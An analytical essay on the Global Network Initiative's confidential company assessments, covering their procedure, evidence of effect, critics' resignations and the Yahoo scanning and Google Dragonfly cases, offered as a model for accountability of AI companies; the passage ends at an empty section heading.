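# The Global Network Initiative as a model for holding AI companies to account

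## What the Global Network Initiative is and how it assesses a company

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, is a membership organisation of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to protect their users' free expression and privacy when a government tells them to censor content or hand over user data. Every two to three years, an outside organisation examines how each company is keeping that promise, and GNI's board, which includes company representatives, judges the company's performance. Membership is voluntary, and the heaviest penalty GNI can impose is expulsion.

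Under GNI, outsiders look at confidential material inside a company, and the public gets a summary. People now want the same arrangement for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, so GNI serves as a long-running trial of it. But GNI's founders were trying to solve a different problem, and much of the procedure makes sense only in light of that problem.

### The founding

US internet companies that entered China in the early 2000s had to follow Chinese censorship and security law. Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog at the end of 2005, and Google opened a censored search engine for China a few weeks later. Yahoo's case was worse. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Hunan province, used a Yahoo email account to send a US-based website a summary of a government directive telling newspapers how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square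 killings. The Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's China operation for the account's records, and Yahoo supplied them. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets.

Members of the US Congress questioned the companies at public hearings, where Yahoo argued that its staff in China had to obey Chinese law. That defence was true but incomplete, which made the problem hard. The chapter *The Global Network Initiative*, in a textbook on business and human rights, describes the problem as one of complicity: only governments have the duty to protect these rights, but a company can become an accomplice when a government violates them.

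Google, Microsoft and Yahoo spent about two years negotiating a common standard with human rights groups, investors and academics, and launched GNI in October 2008. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) counts 22 founding members.

### What a member company promises

*The GNI Principles*, by the Global Network Initiative, commits companies to "avoid or minimize the impact of government restrictions on freedom of expression", and to work to protect users when a government's demand conflicts with international human rights standards. It includes parallel commitments on privacy. The Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* says companies should still comply with applicable law wherever they operate. Where that law falls short of international standards, they should look for ways to honour the standards as far as they can.

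In practice this comes down to office procedure. The public report on the fourth round of assessments, the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), lists what the assessed companies' policies call for when a demand arrives:

- The government should follow its own legal process and explain the legal basis in writing.
- Staff should read the demand narrowly, including on the question of whether that government has jurisdiction at all.
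- Staff should keep a record, even of demands made by word of mouth.

If a government demand looks overbroad or unlawful, the company can ask for clarification, seek help from other authorities or human rights bodies, go to court, or refuse. GNI accepts that no company can challenge every such demand in court, and lets companies choose which to challenge based on severity, cost and chance of success. Companies also have some duties before any demand arrives. GNI's *Implementation Guidelines*, which spell out the GNI Principles in detail, list entering a market with weak protection for speech or privacy as one situation that can call for a human rights impact assessment, a study of how the company's activity there could harm people.

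The GNI Principles cover only two rights and focus on pressure from governments. They mostly don't cover what a company does to its users on its own initiative, such as removing posts under its own rules or mining their data for advertising, although assessors do ask how a company limits the risks of the personal data it stores. The Principles also set no numerical targets, such as a share of government demands that a company should contest.

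### Members, board and money

GNI grew to 125 members in 2025 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). The latest company to join is AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, which became a member in November 2026 after a year as an observer (Legorreta, 2026, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*). Jason Pielemeier is executive director, Vicky Bowman chairs the board and Usama Khilji is vice chair.

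Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) belong to one of four constituencies (companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors), and each constituency selects its own board representatives, according to *GNI welcomes Vicky Bowman as Independent Board Chair*. GNI's *Board of Directors* page lists twelve representatives for companies, six for civil society, four for academics and three for investors, plus the independent chair and vice chair. Those numbers appear to include alternates. GNI's assessment voting form, which is meant to mirror the board, has six votes for companies, three for civil society, two for academics and one for investors. Companies therefore have about half of both the board representatives and the assessment votes.

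GNI gets its funding from members' contributions and from foundation and government grants, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia-style entry *Global Network Initiative*. The US State Department and the Dutch foreign ministry have each supported one of its guides. Companies pay separately for their own assessments.

### How an assessment works

The Global Network Initiative's public *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the rules for assessments. After a year of membership, a company assesses itself and presents the result to the board. Independent assessments follow every two to three years.

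GNI keeps a pool of accredited assessors, which have included law firms, auditors and consultancies. Its Accountability Committee, which is open to members from all four constituencies, accredits and trains them, although the FAQ still lists accreditation as the board's decision. Applicants submit the CVs of the people who will do the work and attest that they meet GNI's criteria for independence and competence. The company then picks any assessor from the pool, negotiates the price and pays it. If a member or GNI's staff doubt the chosen assessor's independence, the board settles the matter by simple majority.

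For twelve months after an assessment, the people who carried it out may not take a job with the company or do further GNI-related work for it. Assessments are at least two years apart, so this ban expires before the next one and does not by itself stop a company from hiring the same firm again.

The process review is the part of the assessment that covers the company's policies, systems and procedures. It is a long questionnaire on governance, risk assessment, the handling of government demands, and openness towards users. Many answers have suggested word limits, such as 50 words on how the company's board oversees the work and 500 on how staff respond to demands. The company may write the first draft of most answers, in which case the assessor verifies them by asking further questions and requesting evidence. Only the assessor may write the sections on the scope of the assessment and on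 strengths, concerns and recommendations.

A company may not use the policies it has written, so the assessor also reviews case studies of how it handled particular events, typically eight. Four should concern specific government demands, two about free expression and two about privacy. GNI strongly suggests at least two more on whether the company's risk assessments affected its decisions.

Large companies receive thousands of demands a year, so the choice of cases matters a lot. A working group of non-company members lists cases it would like the assessor to examine. The company proposes its own, and the company and the assessor then agree on the final set. They can turn down a case from the working group, but the assessor has to list it in the report and explain why. By the Global Network Initiative's count, 68 of the 88 cases in the fourth cycle were chosen in response to suggestions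 from non-company members. That is a high share, but it doesn't show whether the cases turned down were the awkward ones.

**Access.** Assessors read internal documents and interview staff, from the people who process demands up to senior managers. The company may withhold material because of a legal ban on disclosure, lawyer-client privilege, users' privacy, contracts with third parties, or competition. It must tell the assessor what it is withholding, as specifically as it can. The assessor must state in the report whether the access was sufficient and identify any withholding that materially affected the work. One of the main disputes about GNI is how much these limits hinder assessors in practice.

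The company reads the draft report twice before it goes to the reviewers who will judge the company. Each time, the company can correct errors and remove confidential material, and nothing non-public goes into the report without its express permission. A law firm then checks the text for antitrust problems, since the readers will include the company's competitors. Reviewers have three weeks to read the report on a secure website, where they can't download or print it.

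To review the assessment, a task force drawn from the Accountability Committee meets the company and the assessor for at least an hour. The assessor says whether the access was good enough and takes questions, without revealing anything confidential beyond what is in the report. After the assessor leaves, the task force votes on whether the company has made a "good faith effort" to put the GNI Principles into practice and has kept improving. The company under assessment does not vote.

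If the task force cannot reach consensus, it needs two-thirds of all its votes, or eight of the twelve voters on GNI's form, and at least half the votes in every constituency.

| Constituency | Voters | Minimum votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| Civil society | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| Whole task force | 12 | 8 |

The companies therefore cannot approve a favourable finding about a member company without outside votes, and two civil society members, or the one investor, could block it. But an unfavourable finding seems to need the same majority, in which case four of the six company voters could block it. The form has a box for each verdict but none for a vote in which neither gets the required majority.

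The board makes the final decision, called the determination, at one of its quarterly meetings. Before departing from a favourable finding by the task force, it must meet the task force members and the company. The determination is a yes or a no, with no score or ranking, because GNI thinks technology and law change too quickly for a rating to stay meaningful. The Toolkit tells companies to avoid words such as "pass" and "compliance" when they announce the result.

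The recommendations contain nearly all the practical content of an assessment's outcome. For example, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes a recommendation from the 2025 round that the video-call company Zoom set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction. A company may reject a recommendation from the task force if it explains why. The next assessor must check what became of each recommendation, and reviewers treat the company's engagement with them as an important factor in the next determination.

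The assessor's report stays confidential. GNI publishes the determination, a summary of progress and some general lessons in its annual report, and a company can keep any non-public information about itself out of that text. The company should also tell the public about the outcome within six months, in any format it chooses. GNI argues that with less secrecy, companies would share less with the reviewers and governments could learn how companies resist them.

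### If a company falls short

When an assessor's report identifies a compliance problem, the company must write a corrective action plan with a timetable and ways to measure the result, and report on it to GNI's executive director. If the problem persists, or the company does not meet the conditions of membership, the board can place it under special review. The company then has 120 days to fix the problem, and the board can extend this period for as long as it thinks necessary. As a further step, the board can end the company's membership. The Toolkit does not provide for fines or require companies to compensate users.

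### What changed for the fifth cycle

GNI calls each round of assessments across its member companies a cycle. The first covered only Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and GNI completed it in 2013/14, more than five years after its own launch. The fourth, in 2021/22, covered eleven companies. Until then the board reviewed every report itself, all at roughly the same time. The fifth cycle began with assessor training in June 2024, under new rules. *Adapting GNI’s Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* presents the changes as the most significant since assessments began.

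The task force is the main change. Aung explained that GNI had grown to more than a hundred members, most of whom had no part in the determinations, so the board opened the first review to the wider Accountability Committee and kept the final decision for itself. The board also staggered the assessments to spread the work and to fit them around new legal duties, such as the audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Assessors can now take account of independently checked compliance with such laws, and they have guidance for different kinds of business. For instance, a maker of network equipment rarely receives government demands directly, so its cases can concern how it vets government customers before a sale.

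Reviewers used to hear about a case long after the company had decided it. A company may now also bring a current dilemma to the committee in an optional "tabletop exercise" and get advice while it is still useful. If the company later uses that case in its assessment, the assessor checks whether the company's account was accurate and complete.

The staggered assessments have fallen behind schedule. Under the timetable Aung gave in January 2025, nine companies should have had their determinations by the end of that year. Six completed their assessments in 2025, according to Anjum: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia and Zoom. The assessments of others, including Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare, moved into 2026, and GNI will report on them in 2027.

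### The Shi Tao demand as a worked example

GNI publishes only shortened case studies, so it is hard to follow one through every step. Shi Tao's case is public in unusual detail. It predates GNI, so no GNI assessor examined it, but it is the kind of event the procedure exists for. Applying the current rules to it shows what an assessment would and would not detect.

Civil society members would surely put the case on their list. Yahoo and its assessor could decline it if they gave a written reason. They might cite Chinese secrecy law, and GNI discourages cases about which the company can disclose too little for a useful discussion.

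If they accept it, the assessor would work from original documents and interviews with the staff involved, and would record which agency made the demand, whether it followed its own law, how the company responded and whether the company managed to limit the harm. The Beijing State Security Bureau made its demand in writing and named the suspected offence, passing state secrets abroad, so the demand meets the formal requirements fairly well. The assessor would have to criticise how the company handled it, looking at whether anyone in Beijing passed the matter up to senior managers, whether anyone asked what the "secrets" were, and whether staff tried to hand over less than the bureau wanted.

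Even a company that did all of this might still have surrendered the records. The guideline on entering new markets is more useful here because it applies earlier. If Yahoo had studied the risks before entering China and kept its Chinese users' email data outside the country, its local staff would probably have had much less to hand over. This is why the process review includes so many questions on risk assessment, and why GNI wants case studies about it.

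The task force would then discuss the case, but vote on the company's whole record over the period. According to the Global Network Initiative's description of the fourth cycle, the assessment "does not judge how a company handled any individual case"; the case only shows how the company's systems work. Yahoo could therefore have handed over Shi's data and still received a favourable determination, provided its procedures were otherwise sound and improving.

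The public might never learn that the assessor had looked at the case. When GNI released examples from the fourth cycle in *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024), it left out many of the most sensitive ones and removed sensitive details from the rest.

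## The case that GNI assessments change what companies do

GNI's defenders accept that the public learns little from an assessment, but they believe companies would not give outsiders any access without secrecy. GNI adds that confidentiality lets companies ask the other members for advice more freely.

Most people who make this argument belong to GNI or work with it. When the Global Network Initiative (2020) announced the results of the third assessment cycle, Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch, a member organisation, said assessments give human rights groups a unique way to examine how companies handle censorship and surveillance demands. Gare Smith emphasised the "ample access to information". He is a partner at Foley Hoag, a law firm that GNI has accredited as an assessor.

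Defenders also think it matters that the assessments are repeated. A company knows that the next assessor will ask what it did about the last recommendations, which gives its human rights staff a deadline and an argument to use with senior managers. In a statement that Anjum quoted in November 2026, Usama Khilji, GNI's vice chair, named the regular accountability mechanism as one reason GNI is effective.

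Finally, a voluntary scheme can start before a law exists. GNI began reviewing companies in 2011, eleven years before the European Union approved its Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest online platforms assess the risks their services pose to society.

### Five cycles of results

In 2011 and 2012 GNI reviewed the policies and procedures of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Assessors then examined how the three companies had handled actual cases, and GNI published the results in January 2014. Later assessment cycles covered more companies and more types of company.

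| Cycle | Assessed for the first time | Assessed again |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2011–14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | – |
| Second, 2015/16 | Facebook, LinkedIn | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo |
| Third, 2018/19 | Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Verizon Media (Yahoo) |
| Fourth, 2021/22 | BT, Ericsson | Google, Meta (Facebook), Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo |
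| Fifth, 2025 only | MTN, Wikimedia, Zoom | Google, Meta, Verizon |

GNI has not announced a negative determination in any of these 36 assessments. In the first cycle, the board found all three companies compliant with the GNI Principles. In the third, it found that all eleven were making good-faith efforts with improvement over time. Meta (2026) says in its latest human rights report that the board was unanimous in its favourable determination on Meta's fourth assessment, which covered April 2022 to December 2024.

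A record this clean is weak evidence either way. One would expect it if the members take their promises seriously, but also if the standard is easy to meet or if companies that would do badly never join.

The amount of access assessors get is better evidence for the defenders. In the third cycle, they examined 86 case studies and held 125 interviews. In the fourth, they examined 88 case studies and held 114 interviews, and could spend up to six months on a company. That is ten or eleven interviews per company on top of the case studies, far more than a human rights group could expect to get by writing to the company.

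But access of this kind can't show whether companies behave differently than they used to. The Global Network Initiative says its case studies are "not meant to be statistically representative". Nobody can work out from eight chosen cases how often Google refuses a government demand, or whether it refuses more often than it did before 2008.

The published recommendations are also mostly about procedure. After the third cycle, GNI listed three areas for further work: building its Principles into business operations, training more staff, and developing guidance on human rights due diligence (finding out in advance how the business could harm people and acting on it). In the 2025 round, Anjum reports, reviewers praised MTN's digital rights handbook, and the recommendation was to simplify it and adapt it for regional staff who aren't experts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and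 relies heavily on volunteers to govern its projects, received a recommendation to write standard protocols so that it responds consistently to different governments.

### What companies changed

The changes that GNI points to are of the same kind. Anjum gives three main examples among the companies with several assessments behind them:

- Verizon has a team of attorneys for business and human rights. Its guidelines for law enforcement requests from abroad require a specialised human rights review when a demand is high-risk.
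- Google has a council of executives for human rights and has made it part of the company's main trust and compliance council. It has also enlarged its human rights team.
- Meta's head of global affairs and its chief legal officer jointly oversee human rights, and staff can escalate a problem as far as the chief executive. Set thresholds trigger further risk assessments.

Changes like these could matter a great deal in a case like Shi Tao's. An employee in the country making the demand can be arrested and may have nobody to ask. A rule that sends high-risk demands to lawyers abroad gives the employee a reason to delay and moves the decision to people the local police can't detain. GNI publishes too little about individual cases for outsiders to judge whether those lawyers then refuse.

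It is also hard to tell how much of this GNI caused. Anjum says the newer members are using structures they already had, and that the GNI framework helps them make improvements. Older members have been under pressure from legislators, courts, journalists and shareholders for as long as they have been in GNI.

Meta now gives Facebook and Instagram users a more detailed notice when it restricts their content because a government has formally reported that the content breaks local law. GNI wants companies to tell users about government restrictions, but Meta attributes this change to a recommendation from the Oversight Board, a separate body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Oversight Board publishes its recommendations, so an outsider can match one to a later change. GNI publishes only some of its own, so its influence is much harder to trace and people may underestimate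 it.

Meta also published case studies of government requests to restrict political speech in 17 countries in 2025, including India, Türkiye, Vietnam and Germany. It says its GNI commitments guided how it handled such requests throughout the year. The case studies are useful because outsiders can check them, although Meta chose which ones to publish.

### Preparation for European law

The claim that a voluntary scheme can prepare companies for later law has more specific support. According to Anjum, Google added the DSA's requirements to its existing risk assessment process, which the GNI Principles had influenced over the years, instead of building a separate system. Wikimedia based both its GNI assessment and its first DSA risk assessment on the same 2020 human rights impact assessment and 2024 child rights assessment.

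Before its fourth-cycle assessment, the French telecoms company Orange became subject to France's duty of vigilance law, which requires large companies to look for and prevent human rights abuses in their business. The Global Network Initiative describes that assessment as the first to examine how its standards and a law of this kind could support each other.

The Google example suggests that the voluntary work saved effort later. The Wikimedia example is weaker, because the 2020 study came five years before Wikimedia's first GNI assessment and can't have resulted from it. Companies that GNI has never assessed, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, also had to comply with the DSA. Showing that GNI membership helped would require comparing how well members and non-members complied with the law, and GNI's account has no such comparison.

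The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now also influences how companies assess risk. If Google improves its risk assessments next year, the DSA will be at least as plausible a cause as GNI.

### What the 2025 assessments found about AI

AI was one of the four themes Anjum drew from the 2025 assessments, which covered how companies check the risks of their AI features and how they respond when governments intervene in AI. The clearest finding is that Zoom uses privacy impact assessments for its AI features as part of its work on the GNI Principles. These privacy assessments examine what personal data a feature will collect and what could go wrong with it. This is a natural extension of GNI's work, since a meeting summary stored on a company's servers is one more thing a government can demand.

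Other members' AI work has a less obvious connection with GNI. In 2025 Meta introduced a system for WhatsApp that processes users' AI requests in a secure environment where, Meta says, even its own staff can't read the messages. That could limit what Meta can hand over to a government, but Meta doesn't attribute the system to GNI. Meta also published a framework for its most capable models. It covers catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and describes how Meta models the threats, sets risk thresholds and decides whether to release a model. Meta reports on the system and the framework separately from its GNI assessment, which it discusses only in connection with government demands.

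MTN (2026) includes a human rights risk assessment of Zigi, its chatbot in Nigeria, in its transparency report for 2025. Assessing AI risks may be new for the company. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores companies on what they disclose about users' rights, reviewed the policies MTN had in force in August 2025. Its *MTN Group Limited* notes that the company had adopted general AI principles but did not indicate whether it reviewed its AI risks. MTN's GNI assessment also took place in 2025, so it could have prompted the Zigi study, but there is no public evidence that it did.

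### Members and non-members compared

GNI and its members supply most of the evidence so far, and none of it includes a comparison group. The closest substitute is the scores from Ranking Digital Rights, which for years favoured GNI members. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Companies Again Top Ranking Digital Rights 2017 Corporate Accountability Index* (2017) reports that the top four internet companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, all of them members. Its *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* reports that members had the seven highest scores for governance. Rebecca MacKinnon, who then ran the index and had helped to found GNI, said that members had much more thorough governance than other companies.

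The newest edition covers twelve telecoms companies. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* lists their overall scores out of 100, and the table below groups the scores by whether GNI has ever assessed the company.

| Assessed by GNI | Score | Never assessed by GNI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | 57 | América Móvil | 41 |
| MTN | 42 | Deutsche Telekom | 40 |
| Vodafone | 39 | AT&T | 38 |
| Telenor | 38 | e& | 21 |
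| Orange | 36 | Axiata | 20 |
| | | Bharti Airtel | 20 |
| | | Ooredoo | 14 |
| **Average** | **42** | **Average** | **28** |

The 14-point gap comes almost entirely from Telefónica at the top and four companies at the bottom. Telefónica left GNI in 2022. The bottom four are based in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, India and Qatar. América Móvil, Deutsche Telekom and AT&T score about the same as the four GNI-assessed companies other than Telefónica.

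Companies that join GNI probably already differ from other companies before they join. A company is more likely to volunteer if it already employs people who work on human rights, if its investors ask about it, and if its home government won't punish it for talking about censorship. Each of these would raise its score even without GNI. MTN's history fits this explanation. Its score rose from 16 in 2019 to 34 in 2022, the year it joined, and by another eight points over the next four years. Some of the earlier rise may reflect preparation for membership, but most of the improvement came before GNI had assessed the company.

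Governance scores are a particularly poor test of whether GNI assessments change what companies do, because Ranking Digital Rights gives credit for GNI membership. *The 2026 RDR Index* (2026) gave MTN that credit under two governance indicators. Non-members have also been improving on governance. The index records a gain of more than 20 points for e& and gains of at least ten for Axiata, Bharti Airtel and Ooredoo. It suggests that part of the reason may be an EU directive on corporate sustainability reporting, which multinationals outside the EU have used as a benchmark.

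The index also measures what companies disclose, which can differ a lot from what they do. In Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025), which covers large internet companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most. All three regularly assessed how government rules affect free expression and privacy, as GNI would want. These improvements are not evidence that the three companies have started to resist Chinese censorship.

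The more specific results on network shutdowns, a subject at the centre of GNI's work, are better for GNI. Of the five telecoms companies GNI has assessed, three (Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone) committed to pushing back when they consider a government's shutdown order inappropriate. None of the seven it has not assessed did so. The only companies to publish any figures on how often they comply with such orders were MTN, Telefónica and Telenor, all of which GNI has assessed. The sample is small and self-selection could still explain the pattern, but this is probably the best independent evidence that GNI makes a difference.

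Companies that leave GNI offer another test, since each can be compared with its own past. Vodafone pledged to keep implementing the GNI Principles after it left, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* found that it became less open about how it handles censorship demands. It stopped giving examples and no longer stated the legal basis on which it might comply. Its governance score fell by three points, although losing the credit for GNI membership may account for some of that.

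Some of the decline probably has other causes. Vodafone also stopped publishing its rules on advertising content and let its policy on data breaches go out of date, and GNI has little to do with either. Telefónica's governance disclosures got worse too, but it had also stopped working with a consultancy on human rights impact assessments. The only other company whose overall score fell was AT&T, which GNI has never assessed.

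Vodafone's record is awkward for GNI's defenders even if leaving caused the decline. Membership would then have had a real effect on the company, but two assessments would not have made its practices permanent. MTN and Yahoo left in early 2026, for reasons that Ranking Digital Rights describes as unclear. MTN had completed its first assessment only the year before, and Yahoo had been through all of the first four cycles.

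## The case that GNI cannot hold companies to account

Some of GNI's sharpest critics are former members. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, left in 2013, and New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016. Both had taken part in GNI's work from its early years and said they still wanted it to succeed. They complained that GNI could not get enough information from its member companies, or demand enough of them, to vouch for them.

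### Secret government orders

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. According to press reports summarised in Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, the US government was collecting communications from providers including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and was working with companies, or forcing them, to decrypt secure messages. All four providers belonged to GNI. Secrecy orders usually stopped them from acknowledging the government's requests.

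EFF resigned from GNI on 10 October 2013. Its resignation letter said that it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on companies' accounts of their own security to other members, since the law might have prevented the companies from disclosing everything (EFF, 2013). EFF also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses that governments secretly create. In a press release the same day, it added that it could no longer vouch for the credibility of GNI's assessments, which it had considered one of GNI's most significant achievements.

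EFF's claim about audits covers two problems. The first is that a secrecy order stops a company from telling an assessor what it knows, which legislators could fix. The second is that a government might tamper with a company's systems without the company's knowledge. An assessor could then read every document and interview every employee without discovering the tampering.

GNI confirmed that secrecy orders had limited its assessors. In *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014), published three months after EFF left, GNI acknowledged that "it was not possible to assess" how the three companies responded to US national security requests. Human Rights Watch, which had a seat on GNI's board, said the board could not examine this either. The announcement disclosed this gap, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought the finding covered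 the surveillance then in the news.

GNI replied to EFF that government secrecy made its work more important than ever. According to Computerworld, GNI had asked 21 governments in September 2013 to report on their surveillance requests and to let companies tell the public about them. This is a fair answer about who was to blame, but it doesn't make the assessments any more informative.

Human Rights Watch made the more practical suggestion that, even if a company can't discuss the orders it receives, assessors could ask whether it challenges excessive secrecy, protects its users through technical means and lobbies for better surveillance law. Some evidence of this kind was already public. Elonnai Hickok, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, a GNI member in Bangalore, noted that the assessed companies had asked the US surveillance court to let them publish how many orders they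 received. But when GNI published its next results in July 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) still had "almost no information" on how companies responded to specific national security requests.

Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* pointed out that, in addition to the legal obstacles, companies had chosen to withhold material as trade secrets or under lawyer-client privilege. The digital rights group wanted assessors to have full access to data and staff wherever the law allowed. GNI's current rules still let companies withhold such material.

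### Effort instead of compliance

The NYU Stern Center resigned in January 2016 over the terms on which GNI planned to admit telecoms companies. Seven operators in the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue had just agreed to join in March 2017. Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz wrote in the Center's *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) that GNI's board had made a concession to attract the operators. In spring 2015 the board had voted to remove every reference to "compliance" from GNI's Principles and implementation documents. GNI would now assess whether a company had committed to the Principles and was making a good-faith effort to apply them.

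"This is not a meaningful standard," Posner and Labowitz wrote. They assumed that every member was committed and trying, and wanted to know whether the companies met a set of standards.

The vote probably changed less in practice than their letter suggests. In January 2014, more than a year before the vote, GNI had already described the finding as one of good-faith effort and improvement over time. In July 2016, a year after the vote, the Global Network Initiative (2016) still called five companies "compliant" and explained that this meant good-faith efforts. So GNI doesn't seem to have had a strict test to give up for the telecoms companies, and the weakness Posner and Labowitz identified was there from the first published results.

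A company can pass a test of effort while its users come to harm. As in the Shi Tao example, a company with careful procedures may still hand over the records. Assessors can also miss mistakes that harm users. If a company received 10,000 government demands a year and mishandled 1% of them, it would make 100 mistakes, but an assessor who picked eight demands at random would have about a 92% chance of finding none of them. Real assessors don't pick at random, and GNI's non-company members can point them to suspicious cases, but only cases those members have heard of. Companies also get credit for improvement, so one that starts with very poor procedures might pass while they are still poor.

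The Global Network Initiative accepts that its board can't check every government request, and describes its assessment process as a way for companies to learn as well as a form of accountability. There is also a good argument for judging companies by their effort rather than their results, because no company can guarantee that a court will side with it, and a rule against ever giving in to a government would exclude any company that operates under a repressive one.

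Companies' efforts also protect some users. Human Rights Watch describes a case from the first assessments in which a government asked a company to block search results for a news story in one country. The company asked for the legal basis, the government didn't answer, and the company left the results up.

But a stricter test could judge companies only on actions they control, such as asking for the legal basis of a demand and recording the answer, and not on what courts and governments do. GNI could list such actions, check which ones each company takes, and publish the results. Its guidelines already describe many of them, but the board combines everything into one judgement about good faith, so outsiders can't easily tell a company that does nearly all of them from one that does about half.

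### What the first reports left out

GNI's first assessments focused on the products that, "in the company's view", posed the most salient risks to users' rights. Microsoft's assessment did not cover Skype's service in China. privacylawyer.ca's *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance with privacy* (2014), a blog post that otherwise praised GNI warmly, called this a concern and expressed hope that future reports would remedy it. Whatever the reason, the omission was serious because Chinese demands on US internet companies had led to GNI's creation.

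The public also couldn't tell which company had done what, because GNI published the cases in aggregated or anonymised form and didn't say which company had received each recommendation. Access Now objected that outsiders can't hold a company to a recommendation if they don't know who received it, and that it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored one.

GNI has become somewhat more open since. Its 2016 report included some cases that were not anonymised, and GNI now publishes some recommendations with the company's name, but most cases in its public reports remain anonymous. Two press disclosures, one about Yahoo and one about Google, test how much the board learns in return for this secrecy.

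### Yahoo's email scanning

On 4 October 2016, Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. Yahoo was obeying a classified directive. The sources, two former employees and a third person who knew about the events, said that chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell had the email engineers write the program without involving the security team. The security team found it in May 2015 and at first thought that hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned over the program.

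A week later, Menn (2016) reported in *Civil liberties group urges Verizon to shore up Yahoo user protection* that officials said the US surveillance court had directed the search and that the characters were associated with a terrorist group backed by another government.

GNI had announced in July 2016 that Yahoo was compliant, over a year after the security team's discovery and three months before the public heard about it. The directive was classified, so Yahoo could not lawfully have shown it to the assessors, and their finding doesn't show that they were careless. But the case supports EFF's warning, because Yahoo's users could not tell from that finding whether this kind of surveillance was going on.

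Yahoo's case also shows a weakness in Human Rights Watch's suggestion that assessors look at whether a company challenges surveillance. Yahoo had a good public record on this. It had fought a surveillance demand in 2007 and lost, and Menn noted its reputation for protecting users from government pressure. In 2015 its executives decided not to fight, partly because they expected to lose again, although some employees thought the company could have won. An assessor who relied on the public record might well have rated Yahoo highly that year.

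Yahoo's own statements left it unclear whether the scanning had happened. The day after the story, Yahoo called the article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". The Intercept (2016) noted the careful wording; the present tense leaves open what existed in 2015. On 19 October Yahoo (2016) wrote to the US director of national intelligence that it could not respond in detail, and urged him to confirm whether the order existed and to declassify it.

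Members of Congress, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression and Ireland's data protection commissioner, among others, criticised the search or how Yahoo carried it out. A public response from GNI is hard to find.

### Google's Dragonfly project

Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building another, code-named Dragonfly, which would hide results about subjects such as political dissidents and peaceful protest. According to documents seen by The Intercept (2018), the project had been in development since early 2017 and the infrastructure to launch it was already in place. GNI's most recent finding on Google, the favourable one of July 2016, predated the project, so GNI can't have overlooked Dragonfly when making it.

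Fourteen organisations, including Human Rights Watch and EFF, cited the GNI Principles in an open letter asking Google's chief executive to cancel Dragonfly (Amnesty International, 2018). GNI's board responded in private. Unnamed sources told The Intercept that board members confronted Google's representatives in a conference call, and that the representatives were neither responsive nor forthcoming, which angered people within GNI.

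If this account is right, it is more damaging to GNI than the Yahoo case. GNI's main argument for confidentiality is that it lets companies speak frankly to the board, but here the board asked in confidence and learned little. Amnesty's researchers had a similar experience on a call with Google, whose human rights policy staff refused to discuss "leaks".

In a letter that Amnesty International's *China* (2018) dates to 26 October, Google said it intended to confer with GNI partners before launching any search product in China, and to consider their feedback carefully. GNI membership probably helped to produce that promise. But Google made it almost three months after the story broke, when it had already worked on the project for well over a year. Consultation is much more likely to change a company's mind before it has built a product than just before launch.

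A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated Dragonfly, according to the BBC's *China* (2019). In Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019), Joe Westby gave much of the credit to campaigning by Google's employees and human rights groups. Amnesty was one of the campaigners, so it isn't neutral. GNI's private pressure may also have contributed.

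GNI's next assessment of Google covered July 2016 to July 2018, according to Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. Dragonfly was in development for most of that time. One of The Intercept's sources expected the assessment to examine the project closely. In April 2020, GNI announced that Google was making good-faith efforts with improvement over time. Neither that announcement nor *Respecting rights*, Google's own post about the result, mentions Dragonfly. The board may have examined the project in detail and given Google credit for ending it, but users could not tell from either announcement.

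Legal reform would have helped only in Yahoo's case. If US law had allowed Yahoo to discuss the directive, GNI's assessors could have asked about it. No one has reported a secrecy order that stopped Google from telling GNI about Dragonfly. In both cases, the public found out because insiders talked to reporters or gave them documents. The open letter to Google asked the company to guarantee protection for whistleblowers.

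### Money and missing companies

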